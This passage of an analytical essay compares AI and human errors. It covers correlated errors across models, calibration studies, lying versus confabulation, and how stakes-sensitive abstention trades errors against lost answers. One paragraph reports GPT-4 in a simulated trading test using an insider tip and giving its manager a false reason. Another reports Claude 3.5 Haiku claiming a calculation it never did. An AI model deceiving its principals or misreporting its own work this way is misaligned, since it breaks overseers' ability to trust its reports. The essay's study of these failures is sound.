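Astra completed 92.4% of the families, much more than the prediction in the table. A model that gets 97.8% of single answers right should complete about 70% if its errors are independent. If all of Astra's errors had fallen in families that it got wrong every time, it would have completed 97.8%. Its actual score is far closer to 97.8% than to 70%, so its errors must be concentrated in a small number of families, where it is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. This is good evidence against Schneier and Sanders's first claim, although the benchmark looks like support for them.

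The errors also cluster by type. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, and found that extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text and symbols. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 316 of the 544 questions include an image, so the models were roughly twice as likely to answer wrongly when a question had one. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting objects for 23%. Anyone who deploys one of these models would do well to check whatever it reads from an image.

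The benchmark can't show how common absurd errors are in ordinary use, because its makers selected for them. They kept a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if the failure had "shock value". The questions are described as "easy for people", and at least three of four raters got each seed question right. But Faisal reports that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is worse than Astra. If people's errors were independent, the bottom row of the table suggests that they would complete only about a fifth of the families, but their errors presumably cluster too.

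### Admitting ignorance

The second claim has better support, though it is also too strong. The Decoder reports on yearly tests in which NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources for reliability, put false claims from the news to ten leading chatbots. In August 2024 the chatbots declined to answer 31% of the time. A year later they never declined, and the share of answers that repeated the false claim had risen from 18% to 35%. The change followed the introduction of live web search, which gave the chatbots material on nearly every topic, including some that propagandists had planted.

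The remaining answers, which corrected the false claim, must have risen from 51% to 65%. Right and wrong answers therefore replaced refusals in almost equal numbers, with right answers rising 14 percentage points and wrong answers 17. Whether this left users worse off depends on what they would have done after a refusal. But users who had relied on refusals as a warning lost that warning within a year.

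Not all systems are as confident when wrong as when right. For example, most of the SimpleQA questions that GPT-5-mini declined to answer were ones it was likely to get wrong. Systems differ enormously in how often they admit ignorance, and a new version or search tool can change how often a system does so without the user noticing. People vary too, but a colleague who used to say "I don't know" about a third of the time rarely stops altogether within a year.

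### Strange mistakes and ordinary ones

Schneier and Sanders mention chatbot answers that recommended eating rocks or putting glue on pizza. These examples became famous because they are absurd, which also makes them a poor guide to the typical error. Which?, the British consumer organisation, found more ordinary mistakes that a human travel agent could also have made. Microsoft's Copilot gave the incorrect answer that people are always entitled to a full refund if a flight is cancelled or delayed. ChatGPT listed travel insurance as mandatory for visits to Schengen countries, but the law requires it only for people who travel on a visa.

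Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) points out that people easily catch obvious hallucinations, which is a reason to worry less about strange errors. Plausible citations and mostly correct summaries do more damage. This is a problem for Schneier and Sanders' suggestion of training models to make more human-like mistakes by penalising unintelligible ones more heavily. If that replaced absurd errors, such as the claim that cabbages eat goats, with plausible ones, such as a slightly wrong refund rule, users would find the errors harder to spot. The proposal makes sense only if the models' human-like mistakes also come with the warning signs that accompany human ones.

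The strangeness of some errors makes them more convincing. In an earlier trial, Full Fact showed chatbots a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station. Grok identified it as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT traced it to footage of a burning residential building that an Israeli outlet had posted on 26 October 2024, and named the street in Tel Aviv. One of Google's Gemini models also dated it to October 2024.

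A person who was merely mistaken might have said "I think that's Tel Aviv". Few people would give a date, a broadcaster and a street unless they had looked them up or were lying, so listeners reasonably treat such detail as a sign of knowledge. But a language model can produce a precise date as easily as a vague one. Users who trust detailed answers from a model as they would from a person can therefore be misled, and nothing about the answer looks strange enough to make them doubt it.

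### When the second opinion is wrong too

Schneier and Sanders also suggest asking a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the answers, a check that people wouldn't put up with. Repetition catches arbitrary errors but misses those that a model makes every time. Asking a different model, much as a patient might see a second doctor, helps to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

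Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs of models did so 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

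Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, as one would expect. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Part of the reason is probably that good models no longer fail on questions with silly wrong options, and the questions they still miss often have one especially tempting wrong answer, which would attract people as well. Even so, agreement between two strong models is weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it seems.

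*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark, shows how shared errors weaken majority voting. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If errors were independent, a majority vote of 15 models that were each right only 70% of the time would be right about 95% of the time. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority did not always choose it.

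*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) suggests that models from different companies share some of their most confident errors. The four models it compared, from the GPT and Claude families, all got the same six of 46 difficult science questions wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong option, each tended to do so with high confidence. The sample is too small to show how often this happens.

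A little algebra explains why changing to another brand of model may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, look at the simplest case, in which two models each judge whether a claim is true. The probability that both accept a false claim is:

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. With no correlation, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3, they do so about 2.5% of the time, five times as often. This joint rate cannot exceed 5%, the error rate of the better model.

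The group tested 15 open models from five families and read each model's verdict from its activations. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second way of reading the activations it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs. For a second model used as a checker, accuracy therefore matters more than who made it.

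Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no answer key. They ask each model separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that says yes to both must be wrong about one of them. If two models both say yes to both, they share an error, whichever answer is wrong. The check misses cases in which both models get both questions wrong, because without an answer key this looks the same as both being right. When models answer more consistently, the check misses a larger share of their errors.

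These results seem to contradict Tan and colleagues, who found that a second model helped because it often made different mistakes, but the two studies measured different things. Kim's 60% counts only questions that both models got wrong, each with only three possible wrong answers. Tan's group let the models answer freely and looked at all the questions on which one model was consistently wrong, including many that the second got right. A second model can expose a good share of the first one's errors and still repeat the rest.

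People share misconceptions too, and two doctors who trained from the same textbook may give the same bad advice. It is hard to say whether models share errors more than people do, since few studies give both the same test. Kim and colleagues cite one by Wenger and Kenett, which found that models' responses to creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's do. A model's error also reaches everyone who asks, not just the patients of one doctor with a private misconception.

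### People misjudge themselves too

Psychologists have spent decades collecting evidence that people claim knowledge they don't have. This evidence counts against Schneier and Sanders's description of people as knowing where their knowledge ends and saying so. In 2015 Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning published experiments in which they asked people how well they knew various financial terms, some of which the researchers had made up. The more people thought they knew about finance, the more often they claimed to know the invented terms. Giving people an easy geography quiz, which made them feel like experts, also led them to claim familiarity with towns that don't exist. This is similar to the way a famous name could switch off a refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

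People also make up reasons. In a study Nisbett and Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers favoured the one on the far right. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied it could have mattered. Anthropic's researchers observed something similar when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path in the model estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one.

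Human memory can be just as unreliable. The morning after the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, Neisser and Harsch had students write down how they had heard the news. About two and a half years later, they asked 44 of the students again. A quarter were wrong about every main detail, such as where they had been and who had told them, and many of the wrong accounts were vivid and confident.

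Overconfidence alone doesn't separate machines from people. In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, Ghosh and Panday (2026) claim that models also reproduce a well-known human pattern from Kruger and Dunning's 1999 study, in which the people with the lowest scores overestimated themselves the most. Ghosh and Panday asked four models 6,000 questions each and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

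| Model | Right | Average stated confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 99.5% | 18.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4% | 86.0% | 10.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9% | 97.9% | 27.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 23.3% | 95.7% | 72.4 |

The comparison is weak because it depends on Kimi K2, whose results look faulty. Among the other three models, the most accurate isn't the best calibrated. Kimi K2 got 6.6% right on a test with four options per question, where random guessing would score about 25%. When a capable model does much worse than chance, it is more likely that its answers were cut off or misread than that the questions were too hard for it.

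Ghosh and Panday report a standard deviation of 41 for Claude Haiku 4.5's stated confidence and take this as a sign that it adjusts its confidence to the question. But numbers between 0 and 100 that average 86 can't have a standard deviation above 35, so either some of the values were off the scale or the calculation was wrong. Even if the data were correct, the arithmetic behind the hard-easy effect could produce the pattern, since three of the models state an average confidence above 95%.

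A better comparison is whether people and chatbots adjust their confidence with experience. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025), Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues asked both groups to predict their scores on tasks such as answering trivia questions and recognising hand-drawn sketches, and to estimate their scores afterwards. Both were overconfident beforehand, by similar amounts. Afterwards, people tended to move their estimates towards their real scores, while the chatbots often didn't. The extreme case was Google's Gemini on the sketches, which predicted about 10 right out of 20, got fewer than one right on average, and then estimated that it had got more than 14 right.

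This is the clearest difference between people and machines in the comparison, and it supports Schneier and Sanders better than their own examples do. Someone who struggles through twenty sketches notices the difficulty, but the Gemini of that time either had no such signal or didn't use it. The gap may have narrowed, because the models Cash's group tested are now out of date and reasoning models have since proved much better calibrated than others.

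### Lying, bullshitting or confabulating

Critics and researchers often describe machine errors with words for human failings. The choice of word affects what people think should be done, because people treat a liar differently from a patient with a damaged memory.

A lie is usually defined as a statement the speaker believes to be false, made in order to get someone else to believe it. The argument for calling a made-up answer a lie is that the system may carry a signal that it lacks the information, yet answers without qualification. If "Of course!" implies knowledge, DeepSeek's reply about PGGB misrepresented the information it had. But a signal that PGGB is unfamiliar is not a belief that "Perfect Guard Group Buy" is false. Similarly, a student who guesses at an exam question hasn't lied, even if he writes the guess confidently.

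Models can do things that look much more like lying. In a simulated trading exercise that Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn published in 2023, GPT-4 traded on an insider tip, then gave its manager a different reason, although its private notes mentioned the tip. Whatever one thinks about machine beliefs, that explanation, unlike an invented acronym, contradicted information the model had just used.

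The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from bullshit in a 1986 essay. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter has an "indifference to how things really are", which Frankfurt saw as the essence of bullshit. Hicks, Humphries and Slater applied the idea to chatbots in their 2024 article *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They argue that developers design these models to produce convincing text, not to represent the world, so the output is bullshit even when it happens to be true. They separate *soft* bullshit, which only requires a lack of concern for truth, from *hard* bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. They say that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, and that whether it also produces the hard kind depends on whether it can have intentions.

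This account explains why the right answer about Darwin and the wrong one about a birthday have the same tone. It also fits a case that Anthropic's researchers studied. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the cosine of a large number and claimed to have calculated it, but the researchers found no trace of a calculation inside the model. Anthropic's description of the case refers to Frankfurt and bullshitting.

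The strongest objection to calling the models bullshitters is that they aren't indifferent to truth in the way the argument needs. Post-training rewards some right answers, and Kumaran's group made a model abstain more by lowering its internal confidence. Someone who went quiet when unsure of the facts would be an unusual bullshitter. Hicks and colleagues could reply that someone trained these habits into the model and that it has no concern for truth of its own. But then it has no indifference of its own either, just as a thermometer isn't indifferent to the weather. Any indifference would then belong to developers who gave an admission of ignorance the same score as a wrong answer.

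The third candidate, *confabulation*, comes from neurology, where it has a wider meaning than it does for Farquhar's group, who use it only for arbitrary errors. Patients with Korsakoff syndrome, a severe memory disorder, may describe in detail a trip they say they took yesterday, though they never left the ward. They aren't trying to deceive anyone, and they don't notice that the story is false. In 2023, Smith, Greaves and Panch proposed replacing "hallucination" with "confabulation" for language models, because the models produce false detail and don't perceive anything.

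On one influential view, the brain constantly produces candidate memories and a monitoring process rejects the false ones, so patients confabulate when the monitoring fails. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a rough counterpart to this monitoring. It declines to answer by default, but a familiar name can suppress that refusal.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater also reject the word "confabulation". They argue that it suggests a system that normally tries to report the truth has broken down, whereas a chatbot works the same way when it is right and when it is wrong. This is a serious objection to the comparison with patients, but a less serious one to the comparison with healthy people, because ordinary memory also reconstructs the past, and the students who misremembered the Challenger news were using the same memory as those who got it right.

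Confabulation is the closest match for a system making up a meaning for PGGB or a date of birth. It fits less well when the model repeats a misconception from its training text, which is closer to an ordinary false belief. It also leaves out the role of rewards, which the bullshit account gets right. Developers have often rewarded models for filling gaps in their memory, whereas nobody rewards a patient for doing so.

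## Whether answers take account of what a mistake would cost

A made-up meaning for an acronym usually does little harm, but a made-up weight limit for a lift, an example adapted from Kalai and colleagues, could do a lot. A system is sensitive to stakes if, at the same degree of certainty, it answers when a mistake would do little harm and abstains when a mistake would do serious harm. A system can be perfectly calibrated without being sensitive to stakes, for example if it answers whenever it is 85% sure, whether the question comes from a pub quiz or a hospital ward.

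### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point to the recipient, a wrong answer costs L points, and an abstention is worth 0. If the answer has a probability p of being right, then answering is worth on average:

p − L(1 − p)

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero. Rearranging gives p(1 + L) > L, or:

p > L / (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the correctness threshold. The table shows what happens to an answer that is 85% likely to be right as the penalty for errors increases.

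| Cost of an error (L) | Correctness threshold | Average value of answering at 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.70 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.40 |
| 9 | 90% | −0.50 |
| 99 | 99% | −14.00 |

The answer is worth giving only if the harm from an error is less than about 5.7 times the benefit of a right answer. Ordinary accuracy tests correspond to the first row, so they reward guessing.

The formula assumes that declining to answer does the recipient no harm, which is often false. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty C for declining a question that has an answer, because the user then has to look for help elsewhere. The threshold becomes (L − C)/(1 + L). If an error loses 9 points and an unnecessary refusal loses 2, the threshold drops from 90% to 70%. Someone with nobody else to ask should therefore accept a less certain answer than someone who can ring a pharmacist.

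### Watson's threshold and its wager

An older answering system, IBM's Watson, handled these calculations well. In February 2011 it beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the most successful contestants on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Watson gave each candidate answer a confidence score and pressed the buzzer only if the highest one passed a threshold. On an ordinary clue, a right answer adds the clue's value and a wrong one subtracts the same amount, so L is 1 and the threshold would be 50% if only that clue mattered. IBM's engineers also let the threshold change with the game score, since a contestant who is far behind near the end has to take more risks.

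Watson's best-known mistake came at the end of the first game. In the category "U.S. Cities", the clue described a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. The correct answer was Chicago, but Watson answered "What is Toronto?????" with a confidence of about 14%. Chicago was its second choice, at 11%. Watson had bet only $947 of its $36,681, so it still finished the game more than $25,000 ahead.

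Contestants place this wager after seeing the category but before seeing the clue, so Watson's small bet could not have reflected its low confidence in Toronto. The bet had more to do with Watson's large lead. Once the clue appeared, leaving the answer blank would also have lost the $947, so guessing Toronto at 14% confidence was the right decision, even though the answer was wrong.

IBM could make Watson take the stakes into account because Jeopardy! states them in dollars, and because separate pieces of software, which the engineers could connect, produced Watson's confidence scores, buzzing threshold and wagers. A chatbot usually abstains by generating text that says so, without a separate program that compares a probability with a threshold.

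### Telling a model the penalty

A prompt can give a chatbot Watson's advantage by stating the scoring rule, which Kalai and colleagues call an "open rubric". They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer. The prompts expressed each penalty as an equivalent reward for abstaining: no credit, 50%, 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer. With either 75% credit for abstaining or a 3-point penalty for an error, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

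All four models abstained more as the threshold rose. At a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score per question from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four still answered too often and scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on all 4,326 questions. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means that fewer than 90% of the answers a model gave were right.

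Other researchers found almost no change. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave eleven leading models school mathematics problems, medical exam questions and graduate-level science questions, and told them that wrong answers would carry penalties of up to 100. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of the questions while getting more than 10% wrong. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 and found that neither abstention nor stated confidence changed much. Telling the models to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made a negligible difference.

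Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold outside the model, as IBM's engineers had done. Their software withheld an answer if the model's stated confidence was too low for the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this greatly improved the average score of all ten models they list. All ten scores were still below zero because the models were so overconfident on these hard questions that many wrong answers passed the threshold.

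The wording of the rule may explain why some models responded and others didn't. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) offered GPT-5 mini 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, which puts the threshold at 70%. It also required a best guess after each abstention, to count the wrong answers the model had held back, which came to 48%. When the penalty was raised from 1 to 100, the threshold rose to 99.4%, but the model held back 47%. When the reward for abstaining was instead raised from 0.4 to 40, the model held back 78%, although it should then have abstained every time. The model responded to the larger reward, but it doesn't seem to have calculated the threshold in any of these cases.

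Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested the effects of a prompt's wording and its stated threshold separately in twelve versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it lowered abstention by less than one percentage point with that line and by 5.5 points without it. For about 40% of the questions, one model made decisions that no fixed set of beliefs could justify, such as declining to answer at one threshold and then answering at a stricter one.

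These models may have had no usable estimate of their chances of being correct. To test this, Moon showed them their own answer, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. The threshold still made almost no difference. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did take account of the threshold when they were told the probability, but on ordinary questions, raising the threshold changed their abstention rate by only about 3 points.

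The rise in abstention that Kalai and colleagues observed suggests that leading models do better than this. But if a company reports that its chatbot abstains far more when the prompt warns of a severe penalty, the warning may have worked only as permission to abstain. To find out, the company would have to vary the size of the penalty and nothing else.

### Stakes that nobody states

Few users say how serious a mistake would be. They mention that the medicine is for a two-year-old, or that the flight leaves in an hour, and a human adviser infers the stakes. Very few experiments test whether answering systems do this too.

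The largest attempt is a benchmark by Lei and colleagues of 15,000 questions, each rated for how serious a wrong answer would be. They had language models compare four questions at a time and pick the ones where a failure would have the most and the least serious consequences, then converted the choices into a numerical scale. On a sample of 1,500 questions, the ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with one based on the judgements of 25 people. Half of the questions have a definite answer, and the other half call for a refusal, a request for clarification or the correction of a false premise. The models being tested didn't see the ratings.

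Models that solved more problems did not reliably make better decisions about when to answer. GPT-5.6 Sol got 75% of the answerable questions right, compared with 61% for the older GPT-5, but it scored slightly lower once the seriousness of mistakes was taken into account, because it also answered more of the questions it should have declined. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the best score of the 20 models. GPT-5.6 Sol outscored it in fields where mistakes are less serious, but trailed it by a larger margin in fields where they are more serious.

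That pattern looks like insensitivity to stakes, but the comparison alone can't show it, because a model that refused more questions of every kind, regardless of the stakes, would also lose less in the high-stakes fields. A more direct test was to tell four models to weigh the risk of each question before answering. The table gives their scores from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

| Model | No added instruction | Hint about refusing | Told to weigh the risk |
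|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

A plain hint about refusing worked better than thinking about the risk for three of the four models, and thinking about the risk hardly helped two of them. If these models could judge how bad a mistake would be and act on that judgment, the last column should have shown the best results.

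Requests for practical help can even make a system less careful. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models six business scenarios in which the data showed a correlation but could not establish a cause. In one, firms that adopted AI had labour costs 15% lower on average, which might only reflect their size and industry. One version of each prompt asked for an academic examination of the data, and the other asked for management advice suitable for a meeting.

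Between 92% and 100% of each model's replies to the academic version named a specific reason for doubt, such as another factor that could explain the result, compared with between 7% and 18% for the advisory version. Nearly all the advisory replies that did so came from the one scenario that asked how to judge the matter. When the prompt asked for a recommendation or for help in presenting one, only 1 reply in 200 contained such a warning. Okumura then asked the models to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships", and the share with a specific warning rose to between 73% and 100%.

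The academic prompt also included a request to examine causal relationships, so the models were partly just following instructions, but a manager who wants a slide for a meeting won't make that request. The study is small, and Claude Opus 4.7 marked all the replies, including its own, although the author agreed with 90% of its marks on a blind sample of 50. Marking errors are unlikely to explain a drop from nearly all replies to almost none. The advisory prompts were the ones that could lead to staff cuts, so an adviser sensitive to stakes would have given more warnings there, not fewer.

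### Does caution require something to lose?

Zong and colleagues describe an injured person who asks a friend how long they have to file a claim. Answering "You have a year" can be fine or irresponsible, depending on who says it and what is at stake. A friend who has only watched courtroom dramas should say "I don't know". A friend who has just filed a similar claim in the same court might reasonably answer, especially if the deadline is close and the injured person can't afford a lawyer. A corporate lawyer who answers outside their own field and jurisdiction may be breaking professional rules.

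Human advisers also tend to find out what happened. If the claim arrives too late, the friend will hear about it, and a professional may lose clients or have a duty to check that the client filed in time. A deployed chatbot usually has no such feedback, consequences or duty to check. Its parameters don't normally change during a conversation, and most conversations end without any record of what the user did next. If a complaint reaches the developers at all, it is one item in a large batch of feedback. Some systems do get quick feedback, such as coding agents, which can run a program and see the result within seconds, but no comparable test can show whether a stranger took the right dose.

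Some people think better training can't close this gap. The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". On this view, only someone with something at risk, such as a livelihood or a friendship, can take consequences seriously, and a system with nothing to lose can only imitate their caution.

A system can decide sensibly whether to answer or abstain even if it has nothing to lose itself. Watson, for example, staked its money sensibly. Developers can also build a penalty for errors into training, without first giving the model a reputation to protect. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with a reward of 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a fixed penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 10, wrong answers on hard mathematics problems fell from 11.4% to 2.75%.

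People who have something to lose aren't always cautious in the right way, either. A doctor who is afraid of being sued may order scans the patient doesn't need, because the doctor is trying to avoid a lawsuit rather than harm to the patient. Recipients need an adviser who acts on what they could lose, and the adviser's own possible losses help only when they coincide with the recipient's.

Still, caution learned in training can change with irrelevant wording. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer or abstain according to stated thresholds of 50% and 90%. At a threshold of 75%, which it had not been trained on, it answered 1% of questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to more than 90%, even though asking for a short reply doesn't change the consequences of a mistake.

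This result is better evidence about an inexpensive training method than about what machines can do. A version trained on more thresholds followed them better, though the same sentence also undid its caution. Training with penalties for mistakes seems to be enough where somebody has set the right penalty and the questions resemble those in training. Haugeland's view is stronger outside those conditions. Someone with a friend's claim at stake has a reason to think of consequences that nobody listed, and the tests of unstated stakes give little sign that current systems do this reliably.

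### What abstention costs in good answers

Deployers have several ways to make a system more cautious, and all of them withhold some right answers. The simplest is to ask twice. Kalai and colleagues tested a version in which a model writes two independent answers, judges whether they agree, and abstains if they don't. These are the results per hundred SimpleQA questions, without any scoring rule in the prompt. The numbers of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

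| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

With the check, GPT-5 gave 30 fewer wrong answers and 7 fewer right ones. That is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a quarter of the credit for a right one. The check takes three calls to the model instead of one, and it misses any mistake the model makes both times. About 75% of the answers GPT-5 still gave were right, so it would roughly break even if the penalty were 3 times the credit and lose heavily if it were 9 times.

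A simpler approach changes only the prompt. The I-CALM prompt contains a request for the model's confidence, the points for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and five short principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. Zong and colleagues compared it with other methods on PopQA, a question set with many obscure facts. The table shows their results for GPT-5 mini, converted to answers and points per hundred questions.

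| Method | Right | Wrong | Points if an error costs 1 | Points if an error costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 45 | 52 | −6 | −420 |
| I-CALM prompt | 36 | 20 | 16 | −144 |
| Cut-off on stated confidence | 38 | 18 | 20 | −126 |
| Told to say "I don't know" if unsure | 23 | 6 | 16 | −35 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

I-CALM removed about 32 wrong answers and 9 right ones. A simple cut-off on stated confidence did slightly better for this model, but I-CALM did better for the other two models in the comparison. The plain instruction to say "I don't know" removed far more errors, but it also removed half the right answers. Its effect is also unpredictable, because it made Llama 3 8B decline 99.8% of the questions. At a penalty of 9, every method in the table did worse than answering no questions at all.

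### What a conformal guarantee covers

Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee. One is conformal abstention, which *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts from a statistical technique called conformal prediction. The developer first collects calibration questions with known answers. The model answers them all, and software gives each answer an uncertainty score, for instance from its token probabilities. The developer then decides what share of questions the system should answer, which sets a cut-off score. The system abstains when a new answer scores above the cut-off.

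Suppose a developer has 999 calibration questions and wants the system to answer half of what people ask. The cut-off is then the 500th lowest score. If a new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the system will answer it with a probability between 50% and 50.1%. This first guarantee covers how often the system answers, not how often it is right.

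The second guarantee is a minimum for the share of given answers that are right:

(1 − β) / (1 − α + 1/(n + 1)) × c/n

Here 1 − α is the share of questions to answer, c is the number of calibration questions the model got right, and 1 − β is roughly the share of those right answers that are below the cut-off. If the model got 600 of the 999 right, and 450 of these are below the cut-off, the minimum is about 90%. This is close to the share the developer could have counted directly, which is 450 right answers out of 500.

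The second guarantee is also weaker than it looks. The derivation treats c/n, the model's accuracy on this particular calibration set, as its true accuracy, so a set on which the model happened to do well would give a minimum that is too high. Both guarantees are averages, so a model with 90% accuracy overall could be nearly perfect on geography and only 60% accurate on drug doses. Neither guarantee applies to any single answer, and they reflect the stakes only if the developer considers them when choosing the cut-off. In experiments on six sets of questions, the best version that Xu and colleagues tested got an average of 75% of the answers it gave right, which is the break-even point for a penalty of 3.

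The guarantees also depend on new questions resembling those used for calibration, and users ask other kinds of questions too. Moon tested a related method that withholds an answer when the model's adjusted estimate of the chance that it is correct falls below the threshold. With an adjustment fitted to one set of trivia questions and a threshold of 75%, the method scored lower on another set, PopQA, than it would have by never answering.

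### Training a system to abstain

A developer can also train a second model to decide which answers to show. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) marked 8,000 answers from Qwen3-14B right or wrong and used them to train a selector. They compared it with a filter based on the original model's estimate of how likely its answer was to be true, at thresholds of 65% and 85%. On new trivia questions, the filter let through answers to 20% of the questions, and 23% of those answers were wrong. The selector let through answers to 31%, and 14.5% of those were wrong. A better selector can therefore reduce both errors and refusals, which changing the threshold cannot do.

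The same selector did less well on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. It still beat the filter on average, but 43% of the answers it let through were marked wrong, and it scored lower than a system that always abstains. Strict marking, which rejected some valid answers, explains part of this, but correcting a sample of the marks did not raise the score above zero. The group also tried training the answering model itself to abstain, using several reward schemes, but the differences between the schemes were inconclusive.

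The clearest picture of the price comes from the mathematics models that Mohamadi and colleagues trained with different penalties.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 88% | 6.3% | 6% |
| 10 | 63% | 2.8% | 34% |

Training with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers removed about five of them for each right answer lost. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 removed another 3.5 wrong answers per hundred questions but lost about 25 right ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least seven times as much harm as a right answer does good. On logic puzzles, the model trained with a penalty of 20 abstained on every question.

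Each of these models is suited to one level of stakes, and a single model that was given the penalty for wrong answers in its prompt adjusted its answers only weakly to it. A deployer who trains with a fixed penalty has to choose it before knowing who will ask what, and the same chatbot may get a homework question and a question about an overdose within a minute.

Mohamadi and colleagues also passed each declined question to a less cautious model. On the mathematics problems, this chain got 90% right with an average of 1.6 attempts per question. In the version they describe for the logic puzzles, the last model had trained without any penalty and almost never abstained, so the chain recovers right answers partly by giving up protection against wrong ones. Passing the declined questions to a person would keep more of that protection, but someone would have to pay for the person's time.

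## What people do with a confident answer

When a system answers instead of abstaining, the recipient has to decide whether to believe it. Someone who asks for a drug dose usually can't judge the number itself. They can judge how the answer sounds, so its tone matters more to them than to someone who knows the subject.

### Why assurance counts as evidence

It makes sense to treat a person's confidence as evidence that they are right. A plumber who says "it's definitely the valve" will look foolish, and may have to come back unpaid, if the fault is in the pump. A plumber who isn't sure therefore has a reason to say "it might be the valve", and the customer can learn something from the plumber's choice of words.

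A confident answer tells the listener more the more often the speaker sounds sure when right than when wrong. Suppose a colleague is right 70% of the time, and says "definitely" with 80% of her right answers but only 20% of her wrong ones. In a hundred answers, she says "definitely" with 56 right ones and 6 wrong ones. Hearing the word therefore raises the chance that she is right from 70% to 56/62, or about 90%.

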